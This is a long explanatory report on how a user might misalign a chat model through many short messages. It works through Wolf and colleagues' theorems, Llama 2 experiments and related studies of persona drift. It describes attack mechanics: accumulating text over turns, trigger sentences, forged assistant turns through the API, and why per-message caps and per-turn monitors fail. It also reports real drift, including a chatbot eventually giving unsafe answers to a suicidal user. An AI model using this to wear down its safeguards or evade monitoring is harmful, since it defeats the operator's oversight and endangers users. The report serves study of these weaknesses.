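# How a user can misalign a language model through a conversation of short messages

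## What does it mean to misalign a model through conversation?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, with software that builds each reply by drawing one fragment at a time according to those probabilities. Before releasing a model, the companies that build chatbots train it further, rewarding helpful and polite answers and penalising harmful ones, until it almost always behaves as they intend. Researchers call this extra training alignment, and the result an aligned model.

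Training makes bad replies unlikely but not impossible, and how unlikely they are depends on the text that comes before them. A user can therefore try to write text that makes a bad reply likely, which is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks put everything into one elaborate message. Misaligning a model through conversation means using a series of short messages instead, none of which would change the model's behaviour if the user sent it alone. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) expresses the question of whether this can work in mathematical terms, and much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

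### A chat is one growing text

A language model does not remember what the user wrote a minute ago, although a chat window gives the impression that it does. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, calls the interface stateless and tells them to send the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the company's requests as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that programmers don't have to resend it, but the model still receives the earlier messages as input, and OpenAI bills for all of them again each time a new one arrives.

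Write $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ for the user's messages and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ for the replies. Wolf and colleagues then describe a conversation in one line:

$$a_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_t, a_t, q_{t+1})$$

The next reply is a random draw from the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, given everything up to and including the latest message. The function $P$ stays the same throughout, because the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while people use it. When a model seems to change during a chat, only the text to the right of the bar has changed, and starting a new chat restores the original behaviour.

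Suppose a user types "So where am I supposed to park?" into a new chat. The most likely reply is a polite list of options. If the same message comes after forty turns (a turn is one user message plus the reply to it) in which the user and model have traded insults for fun, the most likely reply may well be another insult, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tried something close to this in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* They used five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT everything said so far and asked for the most plausible next reply by one of the people involved. They scored rudeness mostly by counting, with two points for a conventionally rude construction, one for each rude word, one for aiming it at "you", and an adjustment for length. ChatGPT's score rose by about one point every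 15 turns. Early in one dispute, ChatGPT gave a prim remark about being considerate where the real man had sworn at length, but a few turns later it produced "you speccy little gobshite".

ChatGPT stayed less rude than the humans overall, by about half a point. The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about chatbots. First, the researchers asked for a plausible line from someone in a shouting match, so some of the rudeness reflects how accurately ChatGPT followed the request. Second, humans had written the earlier turns, so ChatGPT did not become rude through a series of its own replies. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the conversations came from GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers. The study illustrates how replies follow the preceding text, but it does not show that a polite assistant will become hostile to its user.

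A cleaner design holds the last message fixed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question $x$, let it accumulate context $c$, and asked $x$ again, then compared $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ with $p(y \mid x, c)$. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and whether to grant borderline requests. Grok 4's positions on political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read long political texts, without any debate.

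A model is supposed to use the conversation history. Without it, the model could not answer "and the second one?". Safety training relies on the history too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse a request that looks ordinary by itself when earlier messages have given it a worrying meaning. The attacker exploits this same sensitivity to history, so developers can't fix the problem by making the model ignore earlier messages.

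### Who controls what

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, which use several messages instead of one, describes an attack as a loop. The attacker sends a message, reads the model's reply and uses it to choose the next message. After each turn, a human or machine judge scores what the attacker has obtained. The attack succeeds once the score reaches a preset threshold, and fails if the attacker runs out of turns first. The attacker has no direct access to the model, its safety training data or the computers it runs on.

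This report considers conversations in which a message cap limits the length of each user message but not the number of turns. An operator might set such a cap in the hope that nobody can fit a jailbreak into a few dozen words. In practice, the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, also limits the number of turns, but that limit is high. OpenAI gives one version of GPT-4o a context window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which fits 512 turns if each message is 50 tokens and each reply is 200.

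Li and colleagues also distinguish the judge from the monitor. The experimenter uses the judge after the conversation to decide what counts as success. The monitor is whatever safety check the operator runs during the conversation, and it may cover only the latest turn, the whole session, or several sessions together. A message cap, like a monitor that checks only the latest turn, applies to each message separately, and the attacker relies on this.

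The model writes the replies on an ordinary chat site, but anyone using its programming interface can write some of them instead. Anthropic notes that earlier replies in the history don't have to come from Claude, and that programmers can put "synthetic assistant messages" in their place. They can also write the start of the next reply and let the model finish it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the programmer starts a multiple-choice answer and the model adds a single letter.

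These features have many innocent uses, but they change the problem. Someone who can write both sides of the history can invent forty turns in which the assistant is rude and send them in one request. Limiting the length of the user's messages does little if the user can also write the assistant's replies. In an ordinary chat, the model wrote every reply in the history, and an aligned model's replies are mostly polite. Evidence from invented histories therefore can't settle whether a user could have persuaded the model to write those replies itself. From here on, "conversation" means an ordinary chat unless stated otherwise.

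### Three outcomes that often run together

People use "misaligned" for at least three different results of a long chat.

The user may obtain forbidden information. Li and colleagues count a single output over the threshold as a success, even if the model refuses the next request and its general manner never changes.

Or the user may change how the model behaves in general, so that its replies tend to be bad whatever the next message asks. The theory of Wolf and colleagues describes this outcome. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for it inside three openly available models. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction along which the default helpful assistant sits near one extreme. They then assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second.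 The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). A change of persona therefore makes bad replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. For example, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The third outcome is drift that no one intended. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models kept their assistant persona in coding and writing tasks, but drifted from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical talk about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding, across 23 models from 10 organisations, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since it followed automated coding sessions for up to 1,500 steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps,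 and one hardly at all. Companies have also noticed drift in their own products. Microsoft conceded in 2023 that its Bing chatbot could lose its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, as reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot first points a suicidal user to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

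It is unclear how much of this drift comes from accumulation. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on their axis (it explained 53 to 77% of the variation), but predicted poorly how far the reply would move from the previous one (10%). This suggests that the model mostly responds to what the user has just written, though they point out that this message itself depends on the conversation so far.

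Evidence about one outcome is weak evidence about another. For example, where a conversation tends to drift when nobody pushes the model is a poor guide to what a determined user could extract. Some drift also isn't misalignment. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) separates context drift, where the model loses track of relevant information, from alignment drift, where it departs from its intended values. A model that forgets to write exactly three bullet points shows context drift.

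### Measuring the change

Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The average score over the sentences a model might produce measures how aligned it is. If nine in ten replies score +0.8 and the other one in ten scores −0.6, the average is a respectable 0.66, but someone who draws ten replies independently has a 65% chance of getting at least one bad one.

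The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so 12 successes in 80 attempts make 15%. The judge's mistakes can make this rate inaccurate. Lu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples, leaving about 17 disagreements. That error hardly matters for the persona jailbreaks they tested, which worked 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, but it could matter a great deal for their baseline without a jailbreak, which was 0.5 to 4.5%. For example, if 20 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and a judge catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reported rate is 6.9% instead of 2%.

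For the theory we also need a way to add up evidence. Imagine that one of two speakers is writing the replies, a polite one or a rude one, and that the rude one has a 1% chance of being the author. The odds are 1 to 99, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −4.6. Zero would mean even chances. The convenience of logarithms is that evidence adds: a sentence three times as likely to come from the rude speaker raises the total by ln 3, about 1.1, and five such sentences take it from −4.6 to +0.9, or a 71% chance that the speaker is rude. (Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a blend of two such speakers, well-behaved and ill-behaved, and the running log-odds track which of them currently dominates.)

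Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much of this evidence a sentence supplies on average. Suppose the rude speaker opens with an insult half the time and the polite one only one time in ten. The divergence of the rude speaker from the polite one is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), about 0.51, so each opening by the rude speaker raises the log-odds by 0.51 on average. KL divergence depends on the order of the two speakers. The divergence of the polite speaker from the rude one is about 0.37.

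Dongre and colleagues used the same quantity to measure, at every turn, how far a model's probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 given the same history. Over eight turns of increasingly contradictory writing instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's distance from GPT-4.1 hovered around 17.5 rather than growing without limit. This distance includes any departure from GPT-4.1, even a harmless one, so it doesn't measure how rude the model is.

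### The puzzle

If the message cap leaves room for text worth +1 on the log-odds, a single message raises the rude speaker's log-odds from −4.6 to −3.6, a probability of under 3%. But messages accumulate in the history. If only the user's messages counted, five such messages would bring the total to +0.4, making the rude speaker the more likely author.

The model also replies to each message, most likely politely, and that reply becomes part of the text its next reply is based on. If each polite reply takes back 0.5, the user gains 0.5 a turn and passes zero after ten turns. If it takes back 1, the user makes no progress however long the chat, and if it takes back 1.5, the model becomes more firmly polite with every turn. Wolf and colleagues recognise this resistance and still prove that, under their assumptions, a user whose messages are limited in length can misalign the model. How can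 messages that are each too short to misalign the model do so together, when each reply undoes some of their effect?

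## Why can added text change how an aligned model behaves?

For now, we ignore the model's replies and suppose that a user can send a single message of any length. It isn't obvious why a long message should work better than a short one, since alignment training has made rude replies rare and reading more text doesn't undo that training. Wolf and colleagues explain the effect with a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, which makes precise the earlier picture, in which the author might be either a polite or a rude speaker.

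### One text, two possible authors

The framework splits the model's distribution over texts into an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The prior weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before the model receives any text. In an aligned model it is tiny. The split reflects the idea that a model learns from many sources, each with its own way of writing. Wolf and colleagues give GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia as examples in their slides for the 2024 ICML conference. Grouping the sources that tend towards the bad behaviour into $P_-$ and the rest into $P_+$ gives the formula.

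$P$ assigns probabilities to whole texts here, and the rest of the theory depends on this. Imagine tossing a biased coin to choose who writes. The formula describes a single toss before the first word, after which the chosen author writes the whole text. The opening sentences are therefore evidence about who is writing, and a good prediction of the next sentence has to take that evidence into account. If we tossed the coin again before every sentence, the earlier sentences would not be evidence about who writes the next one.

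Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write $s$ for the text so far and $s'$ for the next sentence. The probability of $s'$ after $s$ is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of $s$:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s\,s') + (1-\alpha)P_+(s\,s')}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

Each author's probability for the longer text is that author's probability for $s$ times their probability for $s'$ after $s$. Substituting this into the top line and rearranging gives

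$$P(s' \mid s) = w\,P_-(s' \mid s) + (1-w)\,P_+(s' \mid s), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

So the next sentence also comes from a blend of the two components, but the ill-behaved one now has weight $w$ instead of α. With no text, the ratio $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is 1 and $w$ equals α. If α is 1% and the user adds text that is a thousand times more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, then $w$ is 91%.

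Taking logarithms turns this into the running log-odds of the polite and rude speakers:

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P_-(s_i \mid s_1 \ldots s_{i-1})}{P_+(s_i \mid s_1 \ldots s_{i-1})}$$

Each sentence adds one term to the sum. Wolf and colleagues call $P_-$ β-distinguishable from $P_+$ if, however many sentences $P_-$ has already generated, the next one it generates adds more than β on average. This average is the KL divergence between the two components at that point in the text. Adding β to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$, or about 1.65 per sentence when β = 0.5. This is a typical factor, because individual sentences add different amounts.

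Added text can change a model's behavior without containing a request. For example, an insult in the prompt makes another insult more likely, because rude authors write more insults than polite ones.

### The first theorem

The framework also requires a negative number γ such that the average behaviour score of the next sentence from $P_-$ is γ or lower, whatever text comes before it. If γ = −0.6, for example, the rude author's next sentence still scores −0.6 or lower on average after a page of pleasantries.

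Theorem 1 then makes the following guarantee. If α is greater than zero and $P_-$ meets the conditions for β and γ, then for any margin ε, however small, some text brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The text needs no more than this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The first of the proof's three steps shows that a suitable text exists. Each sentence sampled from $P_-$ adds more than $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, so $k$ sentences add more than $k\beta$ on average. Some text $s$ of $k$ sentences must add at least the average amount, and for that text $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is below $e^{-\beta k}$.

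Putting this ratio into the formula for $w$ shows that the weight on the well-behaved component, $1-w$, is less than $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}e^{-\beta k}$. This bound shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, so the blend converges to $P_-$.

Finally, the model behaves more like $P_-$ as the weight $w$ approaches 1. The average score of the next sentence is $w$ times the average for $P_-$ plus $1-w$ times the average for $P_+$. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the result can't differ from the average for $P_-$ by more than $2(1-w)$. At the length in the theorem, $e^{-\beta k}$ equals $\alpha\varepsilon/4$, which puts the difference below $\varepsilon/2$, half the allowed margin.

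Suppose α is 1%, β is 0.5, γ is −0.6 and the user wants an average below −0.5, so that ε is 0.1. The formula gives about 17 sentences. If better training cuts α to one in a million, the rude author becomes ten thousand times rarer, but the length only doubles, to about 35 sentences. Each tenfold cut in α adds just 4.6 sentences, because every sentence multiplies the rude author's odds again and a few more are enough to make up for the cut. Within this framework, training can remove the danger completely only by bringing α to exactly zero. The formula divides the whole sum by β, so doubling β halves the length.

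Theorem 2 covers the system prompt, a text that the operator places before the conversation, often to remind the model to behave well. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, a system prompt of this kind delays misalignment but doesn't prevent it. The amount of text the user needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. If each protective sentence lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and each of the user's sentences raises them by 0.5, the user needs about ten more sentences to offset ten protective ones. The proof treats the system prompt only as evidence about who is writing, so it leaves out any special weight that training may give to an operator's instructions.

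### The Llama 2 experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an aligned model from Meta that was released in 2023 and is now several generations old. Nobody knows how to extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they built a stand-in by training a copy of the model on statements that express a bad trait, such as disagreeableness, until it produced such statements itself. Then they sampled texts from the stand-in, gave them to the original chat model one sentence at a time, and checked whether the chat model came to resemble the stand-in.

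They measured the resemblance by KL divergence. According to the theory, the divergence of the stand-in from the chat model should stay below

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,\ln(1/\alpha) - \beta |s|}\right)$$

where $|s|$ is the number of sentences. This curve starts near $\ln(1/\alpha)$, falls by about β with each sentence, and levels off near zero once $P_-$ dominates. The measured divergence, averaged over ten sampled texts, had this shape. A straight line through the first three sentences gave a ratio of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ to β of 3, which is where the theory expects behaviour to turn.

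The behaviour itself was checked by sampling 32 replies after each sentence of ten texts and sorting them by hand into good and bad. After one sentence, all the replies were still good. The share of good replies then fell steeply, and the turn came at about three sentences, close to the prediction. Adding a default protective prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence.

For the two traits they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, Wolf and colleagues put $\ln(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30. Taken literally, these values mean the bad component started with a share between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. A few sentences could overcome such a small share only because each carried so much evidence. If $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 18 and the ratio is 3, for instance, then β is 6 and each sentence multiplies the odds by about 400.

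These figures are rough, because the stand-in isn't a true component of the chat model and the curve is an upper limit that the real divergence may fall well below. The formatting raises a bigger problem. In the experiment above, the statements came with the markers Llama 2 uses to separate chat turns. In another test, Wolf and colleagues needed the chat model to stay well-behaved while reading the stand-in's text, so that it could serve as $P_+$. They separated the statements with plain line breaks instead, and the model stayed well-behaved. For disagreeableness, the divergence remained at 20 or more per sentence rather than falling to zero. The stand-ins in both tests learned from the same kind of statements, so the amount of bad text alone can't explain why only one shifted the model. The theory can accommodate this if the strength of the evidence depends on the format, but it doesn't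 predict which format will work.

### Does alignment training make bad behaviour easier to bring out?

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the plain Llama 2 13B, which had pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) but not alignment training. This model began to produce bad replies after a single sentence, and their share then rose smoothly. Its estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's.

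From this they conjecture that alignment training has two opposite effects. It lowers α, so the model rarely behaves badly unprompted, but it may also raise β by making the bad behaviour more distinct from everything else the model does. Similarly, an insult is weak evidence that its author is rude if polite people sometimes insult others too, but nearly conclusive if they never do.

The length of text a user needs depends mainly on $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by β, so an increase in β can offset an increase in $\ln(1/\alpha)$. If training made both five times larger, the model would seem far safer in ordinary use, but a determined user would need about as much text as before.

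The evidence for a higher β is limited to one pair of models and two traits. The texts also differed in format. Those for the chat model used chat markers, while those for the pretrained model used line breaks, because the markers have no special meaning to a model without chat training, so some of the fivefold difference could come from the format. Wolf and colleagues leave the question open.

### How much the assumptions rule out

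The conclusion in Wolf and colleagues' ICML slides, that a sufficiently long prompt can always misalign a language model with frozen weights, is false without the theorem's conditions. For example, each sentence from a toy model could have a 1% probability of being an insult, regardless of what came before. Insults would then have a nonzero probability, but no prompt, however long, would make one more likely.

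The theorem doesn't apply to this toy model, because the model is a mixture of 1% rude and 99% polite only for each sentence separately, not for whole texts. It writes $n$ insults in a row with probability $0.01^n$. If it contained an author who wrote only insults, with prior weight α, that probability would be at least α for every $n$. Since $0.01^n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, α must be zero.

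The theorem depends on the bad component staying bad after any text, and on the two components remaining distinguishable however long the text becomes. In their appendix, Wolf and colleagues defend treating the model as a mixture by pointing out that many components can always be grouped into two. That is true, but it doesn't show that the two groups meet these requirements. For example, any distribution $P$ is a mixture if $P_-$ and $P_+$ both equal $P$, but then no text favours one over the other and β is zero.

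The first requirement rules out a $P_-$ that behaves badly and then recovers for good. For example, a rude character in a novel can apologise in chapter three and be pleasant for the rest of the book. If $P_-$ can generate such a novel, its average score after the apology rises above γ, so it fails the requirement. A model trained to return to politeness after a lapse might also have no component that meets this requirement.

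Wolf and colleagues looked for evidence that real models contain something like the two components by examining the internal activity of two early Llama models as they read statements for and against 100 traits. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell good statements from bad with about 95% accuracy on average. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that their replies come from two fixed distributions weighted by Bayes' rule.

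Later work keeps the idea that context selects among behaviours but describes it in terms of personas. *R²A* (2026) summarises the account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and later training and the conversation together shape the one it expresses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, that later training assembles the assistant persona from fragments of many speakers. If that is right, no set of training documents corresponds to $P_+$, and α isn't the share of bad documents in the training data. The mathematics still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the components come from, but the story about Reddit and Wikipedia is at best a loose analogy.

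### Can the evidence run out?

The requirement that the components remain distinguishable may also not hold. The first insult in a text is strong evidence of a rude author, but the thirtieth may add almost no evidence, because by then even $P_+$ might assign a high probability to another insult.

Wolf and colleagues show that their argument can still hold if each new sentence adds less evidence than the last. Suppose a sentence adds only $\beta/|s|^\eta$, where $|s|$ is the length of the text so far and η is between 0 and 1. After $n$ sentences the total is still at least about $\beta n^{1-\eta}$, which grows without limit, so a long enough text still works. It may have to be much longer, though. With η = 0.5, the text of 17 sentences in the earlier example could become one of about 275. If the evidence fell as fast as $\beta/|s|^2$, the total would never exceed about 1.64β. With β = 0.5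 that is 0.82, far too little to overcome a starting point of −4.6.

A more recent version of the theory builds in this overlap. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, consider prompts that contain worked examples, each a request with a harmful or harmless answer. (They describe earlier versions of the theory, including that of Wolf and colleagues, as mostly theoretical and without direct validation on realistic model behaviour.) With some of their symbols changed to avoid confusion, the log-odds of the harmful component are

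$$L = L_0 + \sum_i h_i - \sum_j b_j - \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

Here $L_0$ is the starting value, $h_i$ is the evidence from harmful example $i$, $b_j$ is the counter-evidence from harmless example $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the overlap between two harmful examples. Examples from the same category overlap more, so a varied set provides more evidence than a repetitive one of the same size.

Bayes' rule doesn't strictly need the last term, because the evidence from each sentence already depends on the text before it. The term corrects for giving every example a fixed strength, and it can work only for short prompts. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so the correction eventually exceeds the evidence. If each harmful example adds 1 to the log-odds and each pair's overlap subtracts 0.1, ten examples add 5.5 in total, but 21 add nothing. It is implausible that the last eleven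 examples would cancel the effect of the first ten.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the weight of the harmful component from the chance of a harmful reply. In their model, either component can produce a harmful reply. If the safe component does so 2% of the time and the harmful component 70% of the time, added text cannot raise the rate of harmful replies above 70%. A plateau in an experiment would therefore not prove that the text had stopped shifting weight between the components.

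### From a guarantee to an attack

Theorem 1 shows that a misaligning text exists, but not that a user can find it. The proof obtains the text by sampling from $P_-$, which nobody can do with a real model. Wolf and colleagues reply that any text works, wherever it comes from, if $P_-$ is sufficiently more likely to generate it than $P_+$, and their stand-in for $P_-$ produced such texts for Llama 2. They also prove that most sufficiently long texts from $P_-$ work if the evidence doesn't vary too much from one sample to another.

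The reply is convincing for openly available models, where an attacker can train a copy. Someone typing into a commercial chatbot can't do that, and has to rely on intuition, trial and error, or texts made with a different model. But the length in the theorem is an upper limit, and a skilled attacker may find something shorter. The theorem therefore doesn't show how hard an attack is in practice.

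Even when the attack works, the proof guarantees little about the rest of the reply, because the behaviour score applies only to the next sentence. In the Llama 2 experiment, Wolf and colleagues classified each reply by its first sentence, noting that the second could be aligned or misaligned. One sentence is enough for an insult, but a model giving a long set of forbidden instructions might return to refusing partway through. Wolf and colleagues suggest using paragraphs instead of sentences as the unit. The proof would still hold, but α and β would change, and they didn't measure the new values.

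In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) object to the focus on single sentences and offer a theory that avoids it. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it and the only part an attacker may change. They assume that alignment training makes harmful answers to a concept less likely but not impossible, and that rewording can shift the probabilities of the possible answers by a limited amount. From these assumptions they derive a minimum probability that training will produce a model that some rewording can jailbreak.

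Their theory doesn't explain why ten sentences should work better than one, or why earlier messages should matter, except by allowing a better choice of words. Both theories predict that aligned models remain open to jailbreaks, so a successful jailbreak isn't evidence for one over the other. Only Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts that bad behaviour should become more likely as the relevant text accumulates, slowly at first, then steeply around the point where the evidence cancels the prior.

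## Does limiting the length of each message stop the user?

An operator might respond to Theorem 1 by capping the length of each message. If the misaligning text needs 17 sentences and a message can hold only five, the user has to spread the text over several turns, and the model replies in between. Theorem 3 of Wolf and colleagues shows that the user can still misalign the model, provided the cap isn't too low. How long the messages need to be depends mostly on the model's replies, because each aligned reply undoes part of the user's progress.

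### A running total

The idea behind the theorem is a running total of the log-odds. They start near $-\ln(1/\alpha)$. Each well-chosen sentence from the user adds at least β, and each sentence of an aligned reply subtracts at most a second quantity, β′, on average. Just before the model's next reply, after $n+1$ messages and $n$ replies, the total is therefore roughly

$$-\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \beta\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}|q_i| - \beta'\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i|$$

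where $|q_i|$ and $|a_i|$ are the numbers of sentences in message $i$ and reply $i$. The user gains ground in a turn if the message is more than β′/β times as long as the reply.

It helps to divide everything by β, so that one sentence from the user counts as +1. In the Llama 2 experiment, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by β was about 3, so the total starts at −3. Wolf and colleagues estimate β′/β at 1.5 for the same trait, so each sentence of a reply counts as −1.5. Suppose the model always replies with a single sentence:

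| | One-sentence messages | Two-sentence messages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | −3 |
| After message 1 | −2 | −1 |
| After reply 1 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| After message 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| After reply 2 | −4 | −2 |
| After message 3 | −3 | 0 |

A single three-sentence message would have raised the total to zero, where the two components have equal weight. With two-sentence messages, the user reaches zero on the third message, after six sentences instead of three, because the two replies in between cancel the effect of three sentences. With one-sentence messages, the total falls by half a point every turn, so a longer conversation only moves the user further from the goal.

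These numbers are only illustrative. The 3 comes from the test with chat markers, in which the model became misaligned, and the 1.5 from the test with line breaks, in which it stayed aligned. β also differed between the tests. It was about 20 in the second but only 6 to 10 in the first. Elsewhere in the paper, Wolf and colleagues put β′/β between 2 and 3. At a ratio of 2, a user sending two-sentence messages would make no progress, and at 3 the user would lose a full point every turn.

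### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3 keeps the requirements on α and γ from Theorem 1 and adds four conditions about what happens partway through a text.

After ten polite turns about the weather, a rude author and a polite one might write much the same next sentence, so that sentence would carry little evidence of which author wrote it. Wolf and colleagues therefore require $P_-$ to be β-prompt-distinguishable from $P_+$. This means that after any text ending with a badly behaved sentence, each further sentence from $P_-$ must again add more than β of evidence on average. The user can always create such a text by opening a message with one bad sentence as a trigger. Wolf and colleagues checked this condition by giving their two stand-in models a neutral passage followed by one bad sentence. The divergence between the models was lower during the neutral passage and rose to about 20 after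 the bad sentence.

The second condition, β′-prompt-undistinguishability, limits how much the model's replies can counteract the user's messages. After any text that ends with a bad sentence, a sentence from $P_+$ must add less than β′ on average to the evidence for $P_+$. Without this limit, a single polite reply could cancel the effect of any number of messages.

The model might happen to write an unusually virtuous reply, so an average isn't enough for a guarantee. The third condition, σ-similarity, limits this variation by requiring that when $P_+$ writes $n$ sentences, the variance of the evidence they supply stays below $n\sigma^2$. This is the variance the total would have if each sentence supplied independent evidence with variance $\sigma^2$.

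The last condition, positivity, requires that $P_-$ is always more likely than $P_+$ to write any given badly behaved sentence, whatever came before. This condition is quite strong. If a language teacher has just asked for an example of a mild insult, a helpful author may be more likely to write "You silly goose" than a rude author, who would prefer to insult the teacher in some other way. Positivity then fails if the behaviour score counts that sentence as bad. The proof uses positivity only for the trigger sentences, so a user who chose them carefully could rely on a weaker condition.

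### The theorem

Write $K$ for the number of sentences that Theorem 1 requires in a single message. Theorem 3 states that a conversation with $n$ replies can bring the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε if the user writes a total of

$$K + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\beta'|a_i|}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{n|a_i|/\delta}}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

sentences, and that no message needs to be longer than

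$$\frac{\beta'|a_i|}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{n|a_i|/\delta}}{\beta} + \frac{K}{n} + 1$$

The first term offsets the average evidence in a reply. The second is a safety margin for replies that supply more than the average, and δ is the probability that the margin is too small. The third is an equal share of the text that the user would have needed anyway. The final 1 is the trigger sentence, which counts as no evidence in the proof because positivity guarantees only that it doesn't help $P_+$.

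The proof builds the conversation one turn at a time. As in Theorem 1, sentences sampled from $P_-$ add more than β each on average, so some first message must do at least that well. The model then replies. By the second condition, the reply subtracts at most $\beta'|a|$ on average. By the third, its variance is at most $\sigma^2|a|$, so Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of landing far above an average, shows that the reply subtracts more than

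$$\beta'|a| + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{|a|}{\delta'}}$$

with probability below δ′. The user reads the reply, writes a trigger sentence and continues with text that $P_-$ is likely to produce after this particular conversation. By the first condition, some continuation again adds more than β per sentence. Repeating the step and adding up the terms gives the total. The messages aren't a fixed script, because each one depends on the replies before it.

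The paper's main text gives the margin as $\sqrt{n|a_i|/\delta}$, while the appendix opens with $\sqrt{|a_i|/\delta}$. The $n$ enters in the last line of the proof, where δ/n is substituted for δ′, the failure probability allowed for each reply. Wolf and colleagues choose δ/n because the margin has to hold for all $n$ replies. The chance that every reply stays within its margin is then at least $(1-\delta/n)^n$, which is never less than 1 − δ. Without the $n$, a δ of 10% would apply to each reply separately, and the guaranteed chance that ten replies all stay within their margins would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, rather than 90%.

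### The worked example with its margins

The table above left out the margins and the trigger sentences, and they make a large difference. For the trait of disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 20 and σ² at 50, so σ/β is about 0.35. Take δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. A single message then needs $K$ = 3.2 sentences. With one-sentence replies, the limit per message is

$$1.5 + 0.35\sqrt{10n} + \frac{3.2}{n} + 1$$

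This length is 5.7 sentences with two replies, falls to its minimum of 5.5 with three, and is 6.3 with ten. A cap of 5.5 sentences would already let the user send the whole 3.2-sentence misaligning text in one message, so Theorem 3 adds nothing to Theorem 1 for this model.

The theorem becomes useful when the model is better aligned. Suppose a single message would have to be 20 sentences long. In a conversation with ten replies, the limit is 1.5 + 3.5 + 2 + 1 = 8 sentences per message. An operator who caps messages at ten sentences would block the single message but not the conversation. The user pays for this with about 80 sentences of text instead of 20. (Without the factor $n$ in the margin, the limit would seem to be 5.6.)

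Adding turns lowers the limit only up to a point, because the margin grows with $\sqrt{n}$. In the example with 20 sentences, the limit falls to about 8 at around 11 replies, then rises to 13.8 by the hundredth. Wolf and colleagues remark that, with ratios like theirs, the terms proportional to text length outweigh the square-root terms. Within a conversation, this holds only if the number of sentences in each reply is more than about half the number of turns. For example, ten turns would require replies of at least six sentences.

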